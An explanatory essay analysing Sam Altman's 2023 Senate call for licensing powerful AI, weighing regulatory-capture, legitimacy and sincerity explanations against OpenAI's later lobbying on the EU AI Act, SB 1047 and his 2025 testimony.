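# Binoy Kampmark on Sam Altman's 2023 Senate Testimony and Industry Calls for AI Regulation

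## What Altman asked the Senate for in May 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a United States Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. OpenAI had released its chatbot, ChatGPT, about six months earlier. The hearing made Altman known around the world, according to Fortune (2025). By the time he next testified in Congress, in May 2025, he was among the executives urging a hands-off approach, Lima-Strong (2025) wrote in *Transcript*.

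Companies more often lobby against rules than for them, and the dispute over the 2023 testimony is about why OpenAI asked for them. One view is that Altman thought the technology was dangerous and wanted the government to help contain it. The sceptical view is that OpenAI stood to gain, either because the rules would burden its rivals more or because it would win legitimacy, with lawmakers and the public accepting it as a responsible company that was fit to advise on its own regulation.

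Three terms recur in the argument. Regulatory capture occurs when rules, or a regulator, come to serve the interests of the regulated industry. Licensing requires developers to get official permission, which the authority can withdraw, to build or release certain AI systems. A capability threshold is the level of ability or computing power above which a rule applies to a system.

### The hearing

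The Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law planned the session as the first of a series. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it alongside Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the hearing opened with a recording of what sounded like Blumenthal's voice, warning of what happens when technology outpaces regulation. Blumenthal then explained that ChatGPT had written the words and that voice-cloning software trained on his Senate speeches had generated the audio. He asked what would have happened if it had produced an endorsement of Ukraine's surrender instead.

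Blumenthal then said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now had a second chance. Senators returned to that failure all morning, usually by bringing up Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Many of them already wanted to legislate early, and Altman, the most prominent witness, encouraged them to.

Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery and Gary Marcus. Montgomery was IBM's chief privacy and trust officer and co-chair of its AI ethics board. Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, had founded AI companies and was a well-known critic of the field's current methods.

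### The licence, the tests and the audits

Altman (2023) made three requests in his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. First, companies working on the most powerful models should meet safety requirements, which would include testing the models internally and externally before release and publishing the results. To ensure this, the government should consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold, along with incentives to comply. Second, the standards should be flexible, with a broad range of experts and organisations writing and regularly updating them. Third, countries should cooperate on oversight of the technology, possibly through an intergovernmental body.

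Altman's written statement is cautiously worded and leaves room for either a register, which obliges a company to tell the government what it is building, or a licence, which the government can refuse. At the hearing, Altman dropped the milder option. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence from a federal commission. Altman agreed that AI tools should need licences too, and said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic" about a new agency to issue them. Graham later asked why he was "so willing to have an agency". Altman answered that OpenAI had been clear about the technology's downsides as well as its upsides. Graham did not press him, and the discussion moved to product standards for ladders. Altman then accepted that the agency should also be able to revoke a licence, which Graham described as the power to put a company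 out of business.

The fullest statement of what Altman wanted came in reply to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI, that this might not stop them from regulating it badly, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could, on purpose or by accident, use the technology to kill everyone. What two or three reforms would each of them make as king or queen for a day? Altman named three:

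1. A new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", can revoke the licence, and ensures compliance with safety standards.
2. A set of safety standards built around tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before deployment. One such test would check whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", that is, copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
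3. Independent audits, in which experts from outside both the company and the agency would say whether a model meets the stated safety thresholds and performance scores.

Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman replied, "I love my current job", and offered to send recommendations when Kennedy asked whether others would be qualified. He also told Kennedy that he held no equity in OpenAI and was paid only enough for health insurance.

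Altman (2023) took a different tone five weeks later in *Questions for the Record*. Kennedy had asked in writing what Congress should consider when drafting AI legislation. Altman began his reply by saying that any new statute would join "a complex legal and policy landscape" and that a wide range of existing laws already applied to AI, including OpenAI's products.

Altman was less clear about when the licensing requirement would take effect. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed out that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without any licensing scheme. Altman agreed, and said that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He was thinking of the approach to artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and he did not know how far off that was. Yet when Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked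 which abilities should make a model subject to licensing, Altman's first example was the ability to persuade people or manipulate their beliefs. Earlier that morning he had told Hawley that this was among his greatest concerns about models already in use, with an election due the next year. By that test, some existing products might have needed a licence immediately, but nobody at the hearing raised the inconsistency.

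For present-day harms, Altman supported lighter measures. He liked Blumenthal's idea of independent scorecards for AI models, similar to nutrition labels on food, and thought people should know when they are talking to a machine. He also favoured a right for users to keep their data out of training. But he would not support a pause. Marcus, Elon Musk and others had signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. Altman said that audits and safety standards mattered more than a fixed delay. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to begin within six months, so by his account a pause of that length would have had little effect on the company.

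Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, as a precedent for international oversight. He conceded that calling for something similar for AI sounded naive, but argued that it could work because training a leading model takes specialised chips, few competitive ones exist, and the United States has power over the companies involved.

### Which companies the rules should cover

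Ossoff asked Altman to define what the law would regulate. Altman said the easiest threshold would be based on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. He said this threshold would have to come down as more efficient algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less computing power. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. He wanted to send a considered answer later instead of giving examples at the hearing. When Ossoff insisted, Altman gave a second example besides persuasion, a model that could help someone create new biological agents.

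Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked about the perils of a new agency. Altman said it could slow American industry so much that China or another country moved ahead, and it could burden small companies. "The regulatory pressure should be on us", he said, and on Google and the few others in the lead. He wanted more room for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects, which publish their models for others to use and modify. He did not propose to exempt them entirely, since a smaller model can still do great harm. He warned against a burden that OpenAI could handle and a smaller company could not. Licensing could protect established companies by imposing such a burden on their smaller competitors.

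Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, was worried about corporate concentration in AI regardless of regulation. Altman told him that only a small number of companies would have the resources to train the most advanced models. He considered this dangerous but also saw a benefit, since regulators would have fewer companies to watch. He argued that wide access would address the danger, because many businesses could build products on OpenAI's models and were already doing so. Booker replied that he had heard similar promises about earlier technologies and had seen them fail.

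### Two other plans

OpenAI and IBM asked for different things. Montgomery wanted what IBM calls "precision regulation", under which the law governs particular uses of AI and leaves the underlying technology alone. She proposed different rules for different risks, a clear definition of high-risk uses, disclosure to people dealing with an AI system, and impact assessments for the riskier uses. In its account of the day, BNN Bloomberg (2023) drew the same distinction between regulating how companies use AI tools and regulating how they develop them.

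Under Altman's plan, OpenAI would need permission to release a sufficiently capable model, however its customers planned to use it. Montgomery's plan would instead apply the strictest rules to certain uses, such as screening job applicants. Hirono doubted that rules based on use could work for a general tool, because the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud.

Montgomery also resisted a new agency. When Graham asked if there should be one, she said "I don't think so", though she allowed that some tools might need a licence. Booker later got her to agree that she could imagine the need for a specialised monitoring body. Writing in *The Hill* after the hearing, Montgomery (2023) still urged Congress to use existing regulators and not to create "something new from scratch".

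Marcus supported the agency and the licences, and wanted a Cabinet-level organisation. He objected to leaving safety to the companies, whose preferred plan, he said, "boils down to 'Trust us.'" He reminded the senators that OpenAI had promised at its founding to work free of the need for financial return, and called it "largely beholden to Microsoft", its largest backer. Altman said in his written statement that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control the company. Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine AI systems before wide release, in something like a clinical trial.

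Marcus's answer to Kennedy, like Altman's, asked for checks before release and an agency to enforce them. It was more demanding in two respects. Marcus took the Food and Drug Administration as his model, so a developer would have to make the case that a product's benefits outweighed its harms, whereas Altman spoke of passing specified tests. Marcus also wanted outside review before any product went out to 100 million users, which would have covered products as widely used as ChatGPT, however modest their abilities. He also asked for an agency able to recall products after release, and for public money for research into more trustworthy AI.

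### How the senators received him

The senators received Altman warmly. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, called the hearing historic. He said he could not remember large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", and summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". Booker called Altman "a bit of a unicorn" and praised his values. He and Blumenthal both mentioned having already met Altman privately. In closing, Blumenthal said that many industries claim to favour rules and then oppose every actual rule, but that he sensed in these witnesses a willingness to take part "that is genuine and authentic". Even Marcus, who sat next to Altman, vouched for him, telling the senators that his sincerity about the dangers was "very apparent physically".

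Press accounts focused on the agreement. The Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) opened with Altman's statement that government intervention would be critical, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described a consensus for guardrails.

Some of the questions were tougher. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked Altman to commit to not training models on musicians' copyrighted work without their consent. He said creators should benefit and have control over their work, but he did not make the commitment. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about a crowded polling place, and the tweet it wrote directed voters to a made-up address.

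Some speakers also had doubts about the agency itself. Replying to Welch, Marcus used the term regulatory capture for rules that look like action but achieve nothing except to "keep out the little players". He added this to Altman's list of perils and said he agreed with everything on it. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, warned that the companies would "run circles around" a new regulator unless it had money and scientific expertise.

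Hawley, the bluntest, said that federal agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and that this had been happening for a century. He proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies in federal court. Altman asked whether they could already do that, then said that clearer consumer protection laws would be a good thing. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but he thought they were too slow to be enough on their own, since a case can take ten years or more.

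## Kampmark's commentary on the testimony

Searches found no column by Binoy Kampmark on Altman's testimony, so it is unclear whether Kampmark saw the licensing request as a bid for regulatory capture, for legitimacy or for neither. Kampmark, who lectures at RMIT University in Melbourne, has published columns on AI in CounterPunch, Independent Australia and other outlets.

Two other columns deal with AI. One of them, *AI*, is about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology who resigned from Google to talk about its dangers. Kampmark calls the talk of such dangers, "actual or imagined", feverish and attributes much of it to the growth of chatbots. Kampmark advises readers to look at the critics' motivations and asks what they "stand to gain from adopting a particular stance".

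Sceptics ask the same thing about Altman, but the answer for Hinton would not apply to him, because Hinton was leaving a technology company and Altman was running one that would have had to follow the rules he proposed.

The other column came out on 15 February 2023, three months before the hearing, and is mostly about cheating at university. In *ChatGPT*, Kampmark (2023) calls the chatbot a "magisterial shortcut" for anyone who wants to do less work for a better return. In the main example, taken from the Manchester Evening News, student Pieter Snepvangers had ChatGPT write a 2,000-word essay on social policy, which took 20 minutes. A lecturer said it could pass with a grade of 53 and might have been written by someone who had attended the classes.

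Kampmark doubts that this is as new as the alarm suggests. Students could already pay ghostwriters, buy finished essays online or get homework help at any hour from sites such as Chegg. Kampmark quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that ChatGPT was "not particularly innovative" and that Google, Meta and half a dozen start-ups were using very similar technology. The column does not mention that LeCun worked for a competitor and had a reason to play down OpenAI's product. It also does not discuss the possibility that, if LeCun was right, OpenAI had only a small technical lead in early 2023 and might have gained more from rules that slowed its rivals.

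Kampmark mentions lawmakers only as possible users of ChatGPT. He cites Michael Brickman of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who reported that the chatbot had drafted a bill on federal student aid in seconds and then produced amendments that Republicans and Democrats might each have offered.

Kampmark says little about whether OpenAI deserves trust, but expects the company to stop offering ChatGPT for free once its research phase ends, and mentions the paid plan it had introduced for users who wanted access at busy times. Kampmark criticizes universities more sharply, and expects their "myopic" managers to respond slowly. Kampmark also mocks the self-described "global thought leader" Jason Wingard for suggesting that universities should adapt their curriculum every year.

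Kampmark suggests going back to pen and paper, or perhaps the typewriter. The column ends with a warning about "a machine-automated form of unlearning, free of curiosity", but Kampmark leaves the response to teachers and proposes no regulation of AI companies.

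## Would licensing have protected OpenAI from competitors?

A licence can protect companies already in a market, even if officials treat every applicant alike. It can act as a barrier to entry, a cost or rule that makes it harder for new companies to compete. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler proposed that every industry with enough political power "will seek to control entry". He thought most industries would prefer this to a subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new rivals to share the money. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

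AI licensing would have been a new system, and Stigler's theory is weaker at explaining how regulation begins. According to ProMarket (2021), industries have opposed new rules too often for the theory to explain all regulation. Licensing might have helped OpenAI, depending on what a licence cost, how long it took to get and which companies needed one.

### Cost, delay and standards

Suppose that a hypothetical licence costs every applicant $20 million in tests, audits and legal work. A company with $2 billion in annual revenue would spend 1% of it on the licence, while a company with $10 million would need twice its annual revenue. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) points out that heavy compliance costs can entrench incumbents because only large developers can afford them. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) predicts an "insurmountable" barrier for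 many would-be entrants.

Delay adds to the cost. During the review, an incumbent keeps selling its existing products, but a newcomer may have nothing to sell and must still pay its staff. If that costs $5 million a month, a six-month review adds $30 million, which is more than the licence itself costs. Experienced applicants may also have an easier review, even without lobbying. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out an approval scheme for advanced AI, warns that companies with many products are likely to get faster approval and face lighter demands for evidence.

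An incumbent gains further if the official standards match what it already does. A former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up (*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, 2024). According to the hearing transcript, Altman told Hawley that OpenAI wanted to "build on" the standards it had used for releasing GPT-4. Such standards would have suited OpenAI, but a new agency would have needed to learn from an organisation that had tested a model of that kind, and few had.

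Supporters of licensing saw the problem too. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues listed regulatory capture among the risks of their own approach, because private companies hold much of the expertise that regulators need. They also warned that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held licences. Two of the authors, Miles Brundage and Jade Leung, worked closely with OpenAI on these questions and are named in the acknowledgements of its May 2023 statement on regulation.

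### Where the threshold lies

Altman's proposal applied only above a capability threshold, which changes the calculation. Suppose the small firm trains its models for a few million dollars, a new rival spends $100 million on a training run, and the incumbent spends $1 billion. The licence still costs $20 million.

| Which training runs need a licence | Small firm | New rival | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
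| All of them | 200% of revenue | 20% of training cost | 1% of revenue |
| Those above $50 million | Exempt | 20% of training cost | 1% of revenue |
| Those above $500 million | Exempt | Exempt | 1% of revenue |

A threshold of $50 million exempts the small firm, which was never much of a threat to the incumbent, while the new rival, which is a threat, pays 20% more to enter. At $500 million, only the incumbent pays, so the licence puts it at a disadvantage until a rival grows large enough to need one.

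Governments later set their own thresholds, but neither of the two best-known ones required a licence. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps, and a US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that training a model at the US threshold cost about $100 million, and it found fewer than ten developers with models above 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A rule at either threshold would not have covered most start-ups in early 2025. The new rival in the example would have been right at the US threshold.

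The number of companies above a threshold changes as training gets cheaper. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan noted that the cost of training an image-recognition system of a given quality fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. If the cost of training language models fell at the same rate, an ability that cost $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. The $20 million licence would then cost almost nine times as much as the training.

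This is a problem for Altman's plan, because he told Ossoff that he would prefer a threshold based on what a model can do. Such a threshold stays fixed while costs fall, so it reaches smaller companies every year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead favours a computing threshold that rises over time, which would cover only a few systems and keep compliance a small fraction of development costs. A rising threshold would be easier on newcomers, but it would also exempt models with abilities that had needed a licence a few years earlier. If those abilities were dangerous then, they probably still are, so over time it becomes harder for a licensing scheme to cover dangerous abilities and also spare small companies.

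Exempting small companies would not solve this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that such a rule could miss small but influential developers like China's DeepSeek, and notes that OpenAI itself may look small by some conventional measures, such as headcount.

The cost of training may already keep most newcomers from building the most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that the cost of the final training run for such models has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and on that trend a single large run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The invented licence would add only 2% to that. At this scale, the agency's power to delay or refuse an application would threaten a newcomer more than the cost of applying.

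So it matters who sets the threshold. Altman told Ossoff that the list of abilities was "up to you all to decide", but he also offered to send suggestions. A company that wanted protection would set the threshold low enough to cover its nearest rivals, while one that wanted to avoid regulation would set it too high to cover itself. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising its computing thresholds so that it would cover fewer models. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that those companies wanted the rules as a barrier to competitors.

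### Two opposite criticisms

Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro made the free-market case against Altman in *Beware Calls for AI Regulation*, published on the economics website Econlib in July 2024. Crombie had co-founded a start-up after working as a product manager at Microsoft AI. Nicastro was a producer at the Foundation for Economic Education and a research intern at the Cato Institute, both of which promote free markets.

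They argue that OpenAI, which adopted a capped-profit structure in 2019, has to earn returns for its investors, and can do so by improving its products or by getting the government to reduce the number of competitors. They call the agency, safety rules and tests Altman proposed "Hurdles, obstacles, and barriers to entry". In their view, the capital required already makes entry difficult, and regulatory capture would make it "virtually impossible".

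OpenAI did have the incentive that Crombie and Nicastro describe, but they infer its motive directly from that incentive and do not mention Altman's request to spare smaller companies. Their point about capital also weakens their case, because if few companies can afford to compete at the frontier, a licence would keep out fewer competitors.

OpenAI had answered part of this criticism more than a year earlier. Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), about AI systems far more capable than any that existed. They proposed an international authority to inspect the most powerful projects, require audits and restrict deployment. They wrote that companies and open-source projects working below "a significant capability threshold" should be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits".

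The threshold is a good answer to the worry about small firms, at least while it stays high. It does less for a company catching up with OpenAI, which would cross it too. The statement gives no figure for the threshold, so nobody could work out which rivals it would cover.

The three founders also placed existing systems below the licensing threshold, describing their risks as comparable to those of other internet technologies. GPT-4 and its competitors would therefore have needed no licence, so licensing could not have protected OpenAI's sales in 2023. Any protection would have come later, if OpenAI was still among the leaders when the threshold began to apply.

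The statement also suggests that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast the most advanced AI improves each year. Such a limit would bind the leader first and give others time to catch up, but it would also make it harder for anyone to overtake the leader. Competition authorities would normally worry about an agreement among competitors to hold back their products, even one made for safety.

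Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who studies AI ethics, attacked the exemption in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*. Bryson took the exemption to mean that ordinary AI products should escape the checks that other industries accept, such as audits, proof of careful work and qualified staff, while companies close to OpenAI's level would face a heavy burden. OpenAI could bear that burden more easily, Bryson argued, because it was already ahead. In a later note, Bryson called this an attempt to dig a "moat" around very large technology companies.

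The moat argument applies to the new rival in the example, who has to pay 20% more. Bryson's claim about ordinary products goes further than what OpenAI wrote. The founders wanted to exempt smaller models from "the kind of regulation we describe here" and said society's likely approaches to existing systems seemed appropriate, which allows for ordinary product law.

Bryson had better grounds for concern about audits. At the hearing, Altman told Blumenthal, in an exchange about models already in use, that independent audits of a model's strengths and weaknesses were "very important". Six days later he signed a statement that listed audits among the burdens that should not be imposed on such models. He may have meant at the hearing that companies should arrange audits voluntarily, but he did not say so to the senators.

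Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* likewise called licensing insufficient, especially if it covered only efforts above a certain scale. A lower threshold would partly address this complaint and Bryson's, but it would worsen the problem that Crombie and Nicastro describe. Both sides accuse OpenAI of seeking an advantage, but they would change its proposal in opposite directions.

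### Lawsuits instead of licences

Hawley's answer to captured agencies was to let people sue, including through class actions, in which many people bring a case together. He thought the threat alone would be powerful, and asked how IBM would like to face a claim for $100 billion.

Hawley's proposed right to sue would have let newcomers sell products without waiting for permission, and it would have created no licensing agency for incumbents to capture. It would also have applied to ChatGPT at once, whereas Altman wanted licences mainly for later, more powerful models. Hawley's plan would therefore probably have cost OpenAI more in the short run. But Altman did not ask for immunity in exchange for a licence. When Graham asked whether OpenAI claimed protection under Section 230, Altman said he did not think so.

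Lawsuits can favour incumbents too, because a large company can pay lawyers for years and survive a heavy judgment, while a single case might bankrupt a start-up. Marcus said that the courts were slow and that existing law had no good way of dealing with mass-produced misinformation, as opposed to individual false statements. Courts also usually act after the harm, which is little use if a model has helped someone make a new biological weapon. Licensing makes most sense for dangers like that, and lawsuits for the more common harms Hawley had listed, such as false medical advice.

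### Legitimacy and motive

Licensing could protect OpenAI from competitors only if it became law with a threshold low enough to cover them. But a company can gain legitimacy just by asking for regulation, and if no law passes, it keeps that benefit and avoids the cost of complying. The senators' warm reception had already given Altman some legitimacy.

Kapoor and Narayanan argued that a licensing regime would also give AI companies more power in policy debates, because the companies could dismiss their critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology. They called the lobbying for licences regulatory capture.

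The legitimacy argument is easier to support than the market-protection argument, but it is also harder to disprove. A company that sincerely warned the public about its products might win the same trust. The praise Altman received shows that his request helped OpenAI, whatever his reasons for making it.

A selfish reason also doesn't make a proposal bad. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman revised Stigler's theory. The US requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective is expensive, and large manufacturers can afford it much more easily than small ones. This advantage does not show that patients would be better off without the tests. Peltzman makes a similar point about the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer and led many small ones to leave the market.

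Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as requiring both industry influence and a result that goes against the public interest. By that standard, a licence that enriched OpenAI but prevented a disaster might not count as capture. Marcus, who had just criticised OpenAI in front of the senators, also supported licences, so the case for them did not depend on Altman's honesty.

A company's motive still matters when lawmakers have to take its word on matters such as its own test results or where to set a threshold. Lawmakers can also adopt a company's idea while removing some of the company's advantage. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests requirements that increase with a system's capability, free compliance software, grants for academic and non-profit developers, and supervised trial schemes for start-ups.

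### Two studies of capture in AI policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024, in 17 sessions of 40 to 60 minutes. The experts, mostly in the United States, included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. The interviewers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They asked the experts what the industry wanted from regulation and how it tried to get it, then sorted the answers into categories.

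Most interviewees worried that the industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said AI companies had not yet commercialised their products successfully enough to make regulatory moats a goal. The other said the idea of building barriers through regulation did not apply to billion-dollar training runs.

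The experts were much more concerned about influence over the debate. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems and solutions policymakers consider. They mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews and status, the deference that executives receive for their expertise or social standing, in seven. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

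These results fit the legitimacy explanation better than the market protection one. But the sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place at least eight months after Altman testified. The experts were also giving opinions about other people's motives, and they disagreed. One thought some companies sincerely put public health and safety first, while others suspected that companies were seeking political advantage.

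In a later study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms that can enable capture, ranging from lobbying and political donations to breaking existing laws. They looked for these in 100 news articles, 75 from Reuters and 25 from a collection they had gathered themselves. They counted 249 instances and found at least one in all but 11 articles.

That total depends heavily on judgement. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped cases they could not agree on. The list of mechanisms is also broad, so a report of a company ignoring copyright law could count as a capture mechanism even if the company had not tried to influence a regulator.

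Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments used to defend the industry's positions. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%. None of the 11 kinds of argument they identified was a call for stricter rules. The Reuters articles come from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, so they are evidence of what companies said after Altman's testimony, but not of why he proposed licensing. The researchers call their work descriptive and make no claim about what causes capture.

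## What Altman and OpenAI did when rules were proposed

There are four common explanations for Altman's request in 2023, and each predicts how OpenAI would behave once lawmakers wrote actual rules.

| Why Altman asked for regulation | What OpenAI would do later |
|---|---|
| Capture: licences would hold back its rivals | Keep pushing for licensing |
| Legitimacy: the request would win lawmakers' trust | Praise regulation in general but resist binding texts |
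| Sincere concern: the technology was dangerous | Support strict rules, even costly ones |
| Political adaptation: lawmakers wanted to hear it | Change position when the government does |

The predictions overlap because a company with sincere concerns can still oppose a badly written bill, and a company that wants legitimacy may accept a binding rule if opposing it would look worse. A company can also change its mind. OpenAI's record still narrows the possible explanations.

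### The EU's AI Act

The European Union was already writing its AI Act when Altman testified. Drafts placed strict duties, including transparency, traceability and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. Lawmakers disagreed about whether general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, should always count as high-risk or only when a customer put them to a risky use.

A month after the Senate hearing, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published a seven-page white paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022 to argue for a narrower rule. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 by itself "is not a high-risk system", but accepted that customers could use it in high-risk ways. It asked officials to scrap an amendment covering systems whose text or images people might mistake for human work, because it thought the Act's labelling duties were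 enough. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions, and wanted to be able to make urgent safety updates without waiting for a long official assessment.

OpenAI got much of this. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave the makers of large "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing the use of copyrighted training material. "They got what they asked for", Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. But Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI achieved by itself.

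OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had asked for its views and that the Act had since changed substantially. It said it supported the EU's goal of safe AI, and a spokesperson added that the company had backed the separate category for foundation models.

The white paper shows that OpenAI had taken a position in Brussels close to the use-based regulation that IBM favoured at the hearing. It predates Altman's testimony by eight months, so it is not evidence that he went back on what he told the Senate. After the hearing, later in May 2023, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then said it had no plans to leave.

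This episode is poor evidence for capture through licensing, because OpenAI was trying to lighten duties that would also have fallen on smaller makers of general-purpose models. It fits the legitimacy explanation better. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted about its safety measures, but refused to let those measures become a legal minimum.

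Altman's concern may still have been sincere. He wanted licences for models much more powerful than GPT-3, and OpenAI may have thought that GPT-3 itself did not need strict rules. California soon wrote a law aimed at the most powerful models, which would be a better test of his sincerity.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to assess its risks and add reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits. The bill would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and it would have set up a state Board of Frontier Models ("frontier" means the most advanced).

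This was close to what Altman had asked for, though milder in one respect, because developers would not have needed a licence.

OpenAI opposed the bill. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Kwon also argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, partly because of its importance to national security. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of the bill's provisions, and that leaving California would not exempt a company because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

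Kwon's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's request to Congress. But Congress had passed no such law in the 15 months since, so in practice OpenAI was choosing no rule over a state one. Its rival Anthropic, which faced the same costs, concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed them.

Of the four explanations, legitimacy fits best here. Sincere concern looks weaker than it did in Europe, because this bill was about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Capture also fits poorly, since OpenAI opposed a rule that would have burdened any newcomer who caught up with it. Political adaptation does not explain much either, because OpenAI was not following a deregulatory turn in Washington. President Biden was still in office, and his executive order had set reporting requirements for the largest models.

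In March 2025, OpenAI took its case against state laws to the new Trump White House in a set of policy proposals. Nguyen, in *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?*, read the proposals as a bid for freedom from state laws, "especially SB 1047".

### What Altman called "disastrous"

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, opened by praising the light regulation of the early internet and blaming Europe's rules for its weak technology industry.

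Cruz later compared SB 1047 to a "California DMV for AI model registration", referring to the state office that registers cars. He said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated", although the legislature had passed it and Newsom had vetoed it. He then asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI".

Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." He was answering Cruz's question about a hypothetical approval system, not about a bill before Congress. The summary that introduces Lima-Strong's transcript is broader, stating that Altman rejected proposals for developers to vet their systems before release. Cruz had asked only about government permission, which a company doesn't need in order to vet its own system.

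The exact wording helps Altman only a little, because a licence is a form of prior approval and he had asked for one two years earlier. He did not suggest a lighter version, though he could say that he objected only to a heavy-handed one. He said that AI depends on computing power, algorithms and data, and that people would use better products from elsewhere if rules held American companies back on any of these. That is an argument against limits on training data or data centres, but it does not address tests for dangerous abilities, the main purpose of the licences he had proposed.

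His other answers were friendlier to regulation. He agreed with Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk. When Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, asked whether the federal standards body NIST needed to set AI standards, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three witnesses said yes. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough for now. Altman said it was not and that "some policy is good", but added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works". He did not explain his change of position further.

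Marcus, who had vouched for Altman's sincerity in 2023, later changed his mind. "I believed him at the time, but I probably shouldn't have", wrote Marcus (2025), in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*. He now thought Altman was very good at sensing what people wanted to hear and telling them that. He also accused Altman of leaving things out when he told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI. According to Marcus, Altman had an indirect stake through the start-up investor Y Combinator and owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which he later gave up.

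The omissions matter because Altman presented himself as having no financial interest. Some of Marcus's other points are weaker. He wrote that OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act even as Altman testified, but the white paper dates from the year before. He also wrote that Altman was trying to block regulation "at every turn", which is hard to reconcile with Altman's answers to Klobuchar and Schatz.

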